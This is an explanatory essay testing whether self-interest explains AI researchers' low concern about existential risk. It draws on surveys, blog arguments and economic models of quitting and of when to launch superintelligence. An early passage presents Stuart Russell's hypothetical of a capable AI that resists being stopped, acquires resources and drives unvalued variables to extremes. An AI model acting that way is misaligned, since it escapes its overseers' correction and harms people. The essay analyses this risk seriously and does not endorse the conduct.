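# Self-interest as an explanation for AI researchers' rejection of existential risk, and how to test it

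## The argument and the puzzle it tries to explain

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another loss from which humanity's future would never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in *Existential Risk*, covers both the early end of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence poses such a risk. They usually worry that people will build machines more capable than themselves, with goals that nobody quite intended, and will then be unable to stop or correct them. Other researchers find this far-fetched. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely.

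Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research tries to lower the risks they pose. The two overlap, since a technique that makes a system easier to steer often makes it more useful too. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People who compare these estimates sometimes mean different things by catastrophe, such as extinction this century or a permanent loss of human control at any date. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good for everyone, often including people not yet born. Effective altruists took up the risk from AI early and have funded a good deal of the work on it.

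### The 2016 survey

The puzzle comes from a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers responded, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. All had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. Respondents estimated how machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would affect humanity in the long run, supposing that such machines will exist at some point. They divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%.

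A 5% chance is high for a field to assign to disaster from achieving its own goal. Respondents' answers about whether anyone should work on the problem were stranger.

They first read an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A capable machine makes decisions that score well by its objective, and people may fail to write an objective that matches human values. The machine will prefer to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it achieve whatever objective it has. If it optimises *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

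Seventy percent of respondents agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less or much less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Another 28% thought it was as valuable, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research more priority, though the questionnaire defined safety research broadly enough to include policy work on the public benefits of AI.

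A June 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex observed that experts accept many of the claims that suggest reason for concern, but are not concerned. It compared them to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they need luxuries themselves, but who keep buying luxuries because giving the money away would be hard and would look weird. The post also multiplied the shares of respondents who thought that AI might come soon, might rapidly become superintelligent and might have dangerous goals, and estimated that 14% held all three views. Only 1.4% had called work on Russell's problem much more valuable than other work.

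That multiplication treats the three answers as unrelated, and Slate Star Codex conceded that it lacked the individual data to check. Each respondent answered only a random subset of the questions, according to the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) from AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group where Grace works. The published totals still give a minimum overlap. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. If 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on than others, the two groups must overlap by at least 50 + 63 − 100 = 13% of respondents, assuming the random subsets resemble one another. The overlap could also be half the sample or more, so the puzzle may concern anywhere from about one researcher in eight to most of the field.

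Even respondents who gave both answers did not necessarily contradict themselves. The 5% covers every way advanced AI could turn out extremely badly, while the question about valuable work covers only Russell's problem. A respondent who feared that a dictator would misuse perfectly obedient machines could give 5% and still think that working on Russell's problem was a poor use of time.

The 5% figure may also be unreliable. AI Impacts allowed that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated within 122 years, although the second should logically come no later than the first. Someone replying to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that most machine-learning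 researchers have any state of mind that such a probability describes. On this view, they will put a number on a form without believing it. If that is right, much of the puzzle disappears, because most of them never held a belief in a 5% risk that their conduct could contradict.

### McCluskey's list

In July 2017 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, more or less accepted the 5% figure and listed reasons why researchers might report such a risk and continue their work. McCluskey's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) gives rough estimates of how much of the puzzle some of these reasons explain.

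| Hypothesis | Why a researcher might report the risk and carry on | Share of the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Extremely bad" meant something much milder than extinction, such as AI researchers losing their jobs | 10–20% |
| 1 | The risks are easy to deal with | No figure |
| 1a | The risks will be easier to deal with later, when people understand AI better | 30–60% |
| 2 | Fatalism: nobody can do much about the risks | No figure |
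| 3 | Other researchers are calm, so it would be weird to worry | Probably not a large part |
| 4 | The costs of reducing the risks outweigh the benefits | No figure |
| 5 | The risks are too distant to care about | No figure |

These shares are one well-informed blogger's guesses, and they need not add up to 100%, because McCluskey did not mean the hypotheses to exclude one another. McCluskey gave the largest share to Hypothesis 1a, that researchers expect ordinary progress in their field to produce tools for checking what neural networks are doing, and expect enough of these tools to make AI safe. Researchers could hold this view of AI without being selfish.

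It isn't altogether reassuring either. McCluskey expected machine-learning researchers to be more confident of this outcome than outsiders are, for several reasons. They know the technology better, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who doubt the field's tools are also less likely to join it, and those inside it feel pressure from their peers. Neither of these effects makes their confidence better founded.

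In the survey, only 26% of respondents thought Russell's problem was easier than other problems in the field, which is too few for Hypothesis 1 to explain why 63% gave the work a low value. Fatalism as an explanation is harder to check. McCluskey had seen little recent sign of it among researchers, but added that fatalists would not be eager to say so.

Only Hypotheses 4 and 5 concern what researchers care about. Under Hypothesis 4, they weigh a small chance of helping humanity against a large risk to their own jobs. Under Hypothesis 5, they are like most people, who seldom plan more than a decade or two ahead, so they give little thought to a catastrophe they expect much later. McCluskey did not estimate how much either hypothesis explains, and remained unpersuaded by the field's calm because the most promising explanations sounded like "Trust me, I know what I'm doing".

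### The argument from self-interest

The self-interest argument takes the thought behind Hypothesis 4 and applies it to the field as a whole. It has four steps.

1. AI researchers and effective altruists have different goals. Researchers want careers, money, discoveries or longer lives, while effective altruists want to protect humanity.
2. Capabilities research serves the researchers' goals.
3. So researchers would do capabilities research whether or not the existential risk is real.
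4. So their lack of concern is weak evidence about whether the risk is real.

The first two steps are empirical premises, which can be tested by asking researchers what they want and looking at what their work brings them. Premise 2 may be less obvious than it sounds. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that incentives favour capabilities work over work on making AI follow human intentions, but it finds the problem much clearer for organisations than for individuals, and the self-interest argument is about individuals.

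Step 3 depends on an empirical condition that the premises don't supply. If everyone dies, the researchers die too, and they lose their careers and discoveries. The work therefore serves their goals only if their gains from it exceed their own share of the danger.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that this condition will often hold. Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so someone who dislikes the prospect of extinction can still take more risk for private gain than would be good for everyone. The harm may also be decades away, while the gain comes sooner. A researcher who believes that others will build the system anyway will think that refusing to build it makes little difference.

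Some people do reason this way. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years, said in June 2025 that it was happening with or without him: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant." *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which quotes the remark, is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares find some truth in the incentive account but think it "somewhat overdoing things" as an explanation of most laboratories' behaviour. They put more weight on ordinary self-deception and on a professional culture that has grown used to enormous risks.

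Step 4 is an inference about evidence. An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of researchers would continue capabilities research if AI were safe and 90% would continue if it were dangerous. Seeing a researcher continue then gives a likelihood ratio of 95 to 90 in favour of safety, which would raise someone's probability that AI is safe from 50% to about 51%. If only 30% would continue in the dangerous case, the same observation would raise it to about 76%. The argument is, in effect, that researchers' motives push the two probabilities close together.

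The argument has a gap between steps 1 to 3, which concern what researchers do, and step 4, which concerns what they think. A person can build AI for the money and still answer a question about its dangers honestly, especially on a confidential questionnaire like the one Grace and colleagues used. The argument therefore works only if researchers' interests also shape what they believe, or what they are willing to admit.

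Yampolskiy (2021) makes the addition explicit in *AI Risk Skepticism*, arguing that people whose careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. This claim is stronger than premise 1, because two groups can want different things without either misjudging the facts.

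If the full argument succeeded, it would remove one reason for thinking the risk is small, but it would not show that the risk is large.

That reason matters because most people cannot assess the technical arguments and rely on experts. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 67.5% put it more than 25 years away and 25% chose "never". Etzioni presented the result in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that most experts see less of a threat than readers might think. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the experts were indeed worried. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", which was a view about timing and did not show that he was unworried. Both sides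 appealed to expert opinion, and both have since had more of it to cite, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

People are tempted to discount only the experts they disagree with. Yampolskiy reasonably disputes the claim that most AI researchers are unworried, then adds that their views would be irrelevant anyway, since facts aren't settled by voting. Yet in the same paper he defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and he finds that consensus largely among AI safety researchers. If agreement among safety researchers is evidence, then so is agreement among capabilities researchers, unless some difference between the groups justifies discounting it.

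Self-interest is an awkward explanation for that difference, because the same argument applies to people who warn about AI. They also have goals, including funding, standing and a sense of purpose. Warnings serve those goals, so they might warn whether or not the risk is real, and their alarm would then be weak evidence too. McCluskey acknowledged this in 2017, remarking that people who write about AI risk, McCluskey included, probably want to look as if they are saving the world.

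## Stating which claim about motives is being made

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

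Hubinger works on safety, so his staying at Anthropic is easy to reconcile with his worry. Amodei's position is harder to reconcile, because he doesn't think the risk is negligible and Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI systems. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun also builds AI but believes the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

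Some researchers say the risk is small, and researchers go on building AI. People who explain both by self-interest may mean any of four claims.

### Four claims about motives

The different-goals explanation is that researchers may accept that the risk is real but care more about other things. It would describe someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, finds the work thrilling and well paid, and would rather have ten years of it than a safer world without it. Elon Musk came close to this in 2025, when he said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*). He also thought AI would most likely turn out well, so he fits the explanation only in part.

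The motivated-belief explanation is that researchers' interests lead them to believe sincerely that the risk is small. For example, a researcher with valuable shares in an AI company might read one alarming paper and one reassuring paper, and look for mistakes only in the alarming one. She then puts the risk at 1%, and would say so under oath. The interest need not be financial. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Ronald Fisher, a smoker and a founder of modern statistics, whose findings helped others tell Congress in the 1960s that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether he knew better "on some level".

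Selection changes who works in the field without changing what any of them believes. For example, two equally able students might read about the dangers of AI. One takes them seriously and goes into climate modelling, while the other finds them far-fetched and joins an AI laboratory. Neither has deceived herself, but a survey of a laboratory staffed this way will show little worry about those dangers.

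Selection doesn't require selfishness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) argues that even among people who care only for the common good, if each can launch a project alone and acts on her own judgment, someone will launch it more often than is best for everyone. Suppose ten groups could each build a system that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A survey of the builders would then include only people who made that mistake.

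Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea of selection to company founders. They write that some people in 2015 thought making a superintelligence safe might be really difficult, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." But they also quote Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If selection played a role, it favoured people who thought they could handle the danger, including some who thought the danger was large.

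The concealment explanation is that researchers worry in private but say less in public because speaking openly could hurt their interests. It fits a researcher who puts the risk at 20% when talking to a friend but tells a conference panel that it's too early to say. Coxon alleged something like this in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he hears the same people express fear privately.

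Other evidence also indicates that speaking openly carries risks for laboratory employees. In 2024 a group of current and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. TIME described a government-commissioned report that relayed concerns laboratory employees had shared privately with its authors. Neither case shows how many employees stay silent. Some do speak openly. Hubinger, for example, stated his estimate under his own name while working at Anthropic.

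People can also claim to be worried when they aren't. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in about 2015 a talented executive could have raised tens of millions of dollars by telling the right funders that AI might end the world. Many people also read Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as marketing. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that Yudkowsky has been publishing such warnings since at least 2008, when they were close to science fiction. That is a good defence of Yudkowsky, but a weaker one of people who took up the warning after it had become valuable.

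### What different goals leave unexplained

Different goals directly explain only why a researcher keeps working on AI. To explain a low estimate of the risk as well, one has to add that the goals have distorted the researcher's belief, or that the researcher is hiding their real estimate.

If a researcher has come to believe sincerely that the risk is 1%, unusual goals are not needed to explain why they continue the work, since many people devoted to humanity would also continue at 1% if they expected large benefits. The goals explain how the belief arose, and the belief explains the work. If the researcher privately thinks the risk is 20% but says it is 1%, concealment explains the statement but not the work, which unusual goals might explain.

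The two additions also call for different remedies. Anonymity should lead researchers to admit a worry they have been hiding, but it won't correct a sincere belief distorted by self-interest.

### Explanations that need no self-interest

In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Outsiders wondered why the signatories didn't stop working on AI. *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Eth, 2023) offers seven reasons and is not meant to defend or criticise the researchers. In the list, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people at most intellectual work.

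1. Their own research isn't risky.
2. AGI is inevitable, and more likely to go well if they are involved.
3. AGI is far enough away that they can keep working on AI for now.
4. They are committed to science for its own sake.
5. The benefits of AGI would outweigh even the risk of extinction.
6. Advancing AI reduces global catastrophic risk overall, because it reduces other risks.
7. AGI is worth having even if it causes human extinction.

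Someone who cared only about protecting humanity could still believe that her research is harmless, that AGI is distant, that her presence improves the outcome, or that AI will prevent other disasters. Disagreements over these beliefs are about facts. Devotion to science is a different goal from protecting humanity, though not a particularly greedy one, and so is some researchers' wish to see AI replace humanity. Whether AI's benefits could outweigh a risk of extinction depends on both facts and values.

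The claim that their own research isn't risky may apply to more AI researchers than all the others. A commenter on Eth's post imagined calling people who study chemical reactions, develop solar panels or extract fossil fuels all "energy researchers". A solar engineer who warned about climate change would not be a hypocrite. Eth agreed that the point applies to most AI researchers. If so, much of the field's conduct needs no special explanation, and the puzzle of why researchers continue their work mostly concerns the minority who build the most capable general systems.

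Goedecke adds a reason that applies specifically to that minority. Many of those who worry believe that the first superintelligence will stop every rival project, and that humanity needs a safe one to survive in the long run. Anyone who believes this and thinks they can build a safe one has a reason to hurry. Goedecke uses "AI researcher" to mean someone who already thinks AI might kill everyone, so this account explains little about the rest of the field.

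A researcher may decide to stay and then pick a respectable reason. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that engineers now say China will build the technology if they don't, which isn't what people said when OpenAI began. This is a fair but weak reason for suspicion, because competition from China could have seemed remote in 2015 and become a real consideration ten years later.

Researchers may say the risk is small for other reasons, such as different evidence or a different picture of how AI will develop. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises behind what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find root disagreements, those that don't follow from another disagreement. About 40% of these were about causes and effects, 26% were about forecasts, and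 only 11% were about values, although values made up about 17% of the premises.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure.

This is weak evidence against the view that the disagreement comes from different goals, because few guests would tell a podcast audience that they value wealth over safety, and Koçak and colleagues caution that expressed reasoning need not match private reasoning. It is almost no evidence against motivated belief, because a person whose salary had shaped her beliefs would also argue about causes and forecasts.

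Researchers may also demand stronger proof before they take a new kind of catastrophe seriously, or may not know the arguments, which Field's survey suggests is true of the least concerned. An AI researcher with ten years in the field gives a historical reason in *Facing AI extinction* (2023): by 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss it as science fiction.

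### Yudkowsky and Soares on the incentive story

Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss much of the opposition they face by attributing it to incentives, but they think that explanation is overstated. They offer several other explanations of why people at AI companies continue their work.

The first is that extreme danger has become normal. Yudkowsky and Soares write that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei calmly gave an interviewer a 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which is at least 10,000 times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to anaesthesia, where death rates stayed at more than a hundred times their present level for over two decades. Anaesthetists studied safety throughout that period, but seem to have grown used to a rate that looked good compared with the rest of medicine. They eventually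 cut it with a simple set of monitoring standards.

Their account also includes optimism. People underestimate the difficulty of projects they have never tried, and they become attached to a favourite solution. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in two fields, kept recommending huge doses of vitamin C despite contrary evidence. An AI executive with an elegant idea for making superintelligence safe might be just as reluctant to give it up.

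Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some people who talk about the end of the world don't fully believe what they say, because they find no grief or horror in these people's remarks. What a person says in public, what she tells herself and what she expects can all differ. But calm is poor evidence of disbelief, because people can stay calm about dangers they believe are real, as surgeons do.

Most of this rests on history, on conversations with the founders before they started their companies, and on guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares label as guesses. Their account also gives self-interest a larger role than their verdict on the incentive story suggests. They end by describing conduct that is hugely profitable in the short term and harmful for complicated reasons that people "could easily find some excuse not to believe", which is close to motivated belief. They doubt that most researchers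 have coolly weighed the danger and decided that the money is worth it.

### What each explanation predicts

These predictions are tendencies. Someone could fit several rows at once.

| Explanation | Private belief | Public statements | Behaviour | Views after leaving the industry | A slowdown that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | Risk may be large | Match private belief | Continues while the work pays personally | Unchanged | Opposes it if delay costs more than the added safety is worth personally |
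| Motivated belief | Risk is small | Match private belief | Continues with a clear conscience | Estimate drifts upwards | Sees no need |
| Selection | Small among those who stay | Match private belief | Worried people leave or never join | Leavers were already worried | Little support inside, more outside |
| Concealment | Larger than stated | Understate the risk | Continues for some further reason | Speaks more freely at once | More support anonymously than by name |
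| Different evidence or standards of proof | Risk is small | Match private belief | Continues | Change only with new evidence | Sees no need yet |
| Unfamiliarity | Small, or no settled view | Dismissive or vague | Continues | Change on meeting the arguments | Little support until then |
| Someone will build it anyway | Risk is large | Match private belief | Continues, preferably at a careful company | Unchanged | Supports it |
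| Normalised danger | Risk is large | A large number in a calm tone | Continues | Same number, more alarm | Lukewarm |
| Optimism | Manageable, given the right plan | Match private belief | Pushes ahead with the plan | Estimate rises as attachment to the plan fades | Sees little need |
| Stated but not felt | Large in words, small in expectation | Large | Lives as if the risk were small | Unchanged | Endorses it but gives up little for it |

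The observations that people usually cite cannot distinguish between some of these rows. A researcher who continues to build AI may think the risk is 20% and care little about humanity, or think it is 0.1% and care a great deal. Economists have long faced the same problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and argues for asking people directly for their probabilities.

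Asking researchers for the probability of existential catastrophe doesn't separate motivated belief from honest disagreement, since both produce a sincere low number. Telling them apart takes a specially designed experiment like the one in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Participants give their median guess on a question, then judge whether a message saying the truth is above or below that guess is real or fake news. Because they think the two directions are equally likely, an unbiased person should trust both messages equally. Someone who trusts the more welcome message more is reasoning from a motive. Ordinary surveys about AI risk don't include such a test.

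Comparing groups can leave the same ambiguity. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than staff at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff may have seen better evidence, but they also have a stronger motive to believe that their product will transform the world.

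Motivated belief and selection both predict that people inside the industry will worry less than people outside it. To tell them apart, someone would have to follow the same people before and after they join. Similarly, if a researcher resigns and then warns the public, her warning alone doesn't show whether she had been hiding a long-held fear or began to think differently once the salary stopped.

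A researcher with different goals is also hard to distinguish from one who believes someone else will build AI anyway, because either may admit to a large risk and carry on. Support for a slowdown that binds everyone is a better test, since rivals would have to slow down too. Even then, a selfish researcher might support it if she values her own survival enough.

In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it held 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement counts against the view that laboratory staff uniformly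 put their careers first. But signing it required little sacrifice, and asking for tools to slow development is easier than agreeing to use them. The anonymous signatories may have feared for their jobs, as concealment would predict, or may just have disliked publicity.

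## Calculating what a self-interested researcher would do

Step 3 of the self-interest argument holds only if a researcher's gains from her work exceed her own share of the danger. The result of that comparison depends on whether she is choosing only her own actions or everyone's.

### One researcher's choice

McCluskey did a version of this calculation in 2017, under Hypothesis 4 of the Bayesian Investor list. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% risk of extinction, and that working on it would give her a 0.01% chance of averting it and a 50% risk of losing her job. Her chance of saving humanity is 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million. Her expected loss is half a job, and 0.5 ÷ 0.000005 = 100,000, so working on the risk makes sense only if she values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as her job.

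McCluskey wouldn't be surprised if researchers fell short of this standard, though it isn't a saintly one. With 8 billion people alive, it amounts to one job for every 80,000 lives, so anyone who would give up her job to save a small city would meet it. Many people would probably say they'd do that if the city were in front of them and the rescue were certain, but five chances in a million of saving everybody feels quite different.

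A purely selfish researcher values humanity's survival only because it includes her own. If her life is worth ten times as much to her as her job, she falls short of McCluskey's ratio by a factor of 10,000. The 50% risk to her job is probably too high today, because the leading laboratories pay people to work on safety, but lowering it to 5% still leaves her short by a factor of 1,000.

The researcher in McCluskey's example has almost no influence. Katja Grace's 2022 page for AI Impacts describes someone with a lot of influence, who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. This person believes that at some size a model will threaten humanity, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that this one will. She values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as her career. The expected benefit of calling off the project is therefore worth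 less than a tenth of her career to her, and if she would lose more than that by calling it off, she deploys the model.

Next year somebody faces the same choice about a larger model. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, then seventy of them together carry a risk of about 50%, although nobody accepted more than 1% at a time.

Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. Grace's other example is a customer who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The customer believes that systems like this lawyer are gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about that, but one purchase adds very little to the problem and saves a lot of money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that companies count the immediate benefits of deploying AI while the risk of misalignment falls on society.

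However, research also benefits people other than the researcher. Someone who helps to cure a disease receives a tiny part of what the cure is worth. If AI turns out to be safe, selfish people may do too little AI research. Externalities can make private and public interests differ, but we can't infer from their existence alone whether selfish people will do too much research or too little.

Competition further weakens the selfish reason to stop. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference her choice makes, given what others would do anyway. If Grace's project leader thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous model whatever she does, cancelling her own deployment removes only a tenth of the 1% risk. Ten project leaders could all reason this way and deploy, and each would have been right to expect the others to deploy.

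*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the race into a formula. A leader and a follower compete for a prize worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and goes safely with probability π, and if it goes badly each player loses *D*. The leader breaks even when

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

A planner who looks after both players counts the ruin twice, and so needs

*V* = [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*] / π.

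With *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and π = 0.9, the leader deploys once the prize is worth 2.2, while the planner would wait until it is worth 3.3. The leader deploys too early even though it fully accounts for its own destruction, so the paper concludes that voluntary compliance with safety standards won't be enough. This example has only one other player, and the gap would be enormous if it included eight billion bystanders who would share the destruction but not the prize.

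### What quitting is worth

Governments put a price on small risks of death. If people will pay $1,000 each, on average, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, economists say they value a statistical life at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, but this section uses $10 million to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a researcher would lower the probability of extinction by one in ten million if she quit. This would be true if, for example, AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, she does one hundred-thousandth of the work responsible for that risk, and other people would do nine-tenths of her share if she left. These values are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

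Her own gain from quitting is then $10 million ÷ 10 million, or $1, and hardly anyone would give up a job for that. The gain to all 8 billion people is $8 billion, or 800 lives saved on average. So even if two researchers agree on all the facts, a selfish one would stay while one who values everyone's life equally would quit.

The one in ten million could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more either way.

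| How much quitting lowers the risk | Worth to her | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | 8 |
| 1 in ten million | $1 | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | 80 million |

If quitting would cost a researcher $1 million over her career, it would be in her interest only if it lowered existential risk by at least ten percentage points. If she also counts the lives of her partner and two children, and values each as much as her own, the threshold falls to 2.5 points, which is still far more than almost any employee could achieve.

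The overall size of the risk barely matters to this decision. Whether she puts p(doom) at 1% or 50%, she would care only about the small part of the risk that depends on her. A selfish employee would therefore carry on whether or not the danger is real, which supports the third step of the self-interest argument, at least for ordinary employees.

Both the size and the direction of the effect are uncertain. If she leaves, her replacement may be more careless, or her employer may fall behind a less scrupulous rival. If she thinks there's a 60% chance that quitting lowers the risk by one in ten million and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected benefit shrinks to 20 cents for her and 160 lives for the world. If the two percentages are reversed, quitting causes 160 expected deaths.

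These considerations don't affect the choice of the selfish researcher, who was staying anyway, but they can decide what the altruist does. Two people who care only about humanity can make opposite choices because one trusts her laboratory more than its competitors and the other doesn't.

### Choosing a date for everyone

Now suppose the researcher could decide when, or whether, the whole world launches superintelligence. Nobody is in this position, but people who say that AI is worth the risk are usually answering this kind of question. Her influence is no longer tiny, so if launching carries a large risk to humanity, her decision to launch carries an equally large risk to her. Waiting is also dangerous, since another disaster may strike first or she may die of old age.

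Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a minimalist model by Damon Binder that weighs these dangers. Let *d* be the yearly rate of background risk, meaning the risk of extinction from everything except superintelligence. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence causes extinction if people launch it now, and let safety research reduce *p* at a proportional rate *r* each year. The only aim is to reach a good outcome eventually. If humanity waits *t* years, its chance of doing so is the chance of surviving the wait times the chance of a safe launch:

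*P*(*t*) = e^(−*dt*) × [1 − *p*(*t*)].

One more year of waiting loses about *d*(1 − *p*), because a disaster might strike before a launch that would have gone well. It gains about *rp*, because the launch becomes safer. The best moment comes when the two are equal:

*d*(1 − *p*) = *rp*, which gives *p** = *d* / (*d* + *r*).

Waiting is better than launching only if the AI risk is above *p**. If background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, *p** is about 1%. A planner for humanity should then wait if the AI risk is 5%, or even 2%.

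A selfish person has a larger *d*, because she misses the good outcome if she dies from any cause. In rich countries the chance of dying within a year is very roughly 0.2% at age 35 and 2% at age 70. Adding the 0.1% gives these thresholds.

| Whose risk | Yearly background risk | Launch below, if AI risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
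| A person of 35 | 0.3% | 23% | 3% | 0.6% |
| A person of 70 | 2.1% | 68% | 17% | 4% |

So selfish people should accept more risk than humanity should, and selfish old people should accept much more. But the 35-year-old is cautious enough to turn down a 5% risk if safety work is making steady progress.

Because of the gap between the thresholds, safety research can make the world more dangerous. In the middle column, suppose the risk is stuck at 4%, where neither humanity nor the 35-year-old wants a launch. Someone then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 2%. The 35-year-old will now launch if she can, although humanity would do better to wait.

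### The longer-life calculation

Bostrom estimates how long people would live, whereas Binder's model includes only whether they reach the good outcome. In his paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He supposes that aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left.

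If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now beats never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limits would be 98.6% and 67%.

The 97% limit rests on assumptions very favorable to a selfish person gambling on AI, and it falls sharply without them. One is that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much to her today as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years of life now, the ordinary 40 are worth about 18, and the limit drops to 44%. The 97% also leaves out most people's aversion to gambling with their lives. Bostrom says few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the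 spot.

Comparing "now" with "never" also leaves out waiting. When Bostrom allows a delay, without discounting, the launch threshold becomes

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is nearly Binder's formula with a personal death rate in place of *d*. For safety progress of 10% a year it comes to 19%. A world facing a 5% risk should launch immediately, one facing 20% should wait eight months, and one facing 50% should wait more than nine years.

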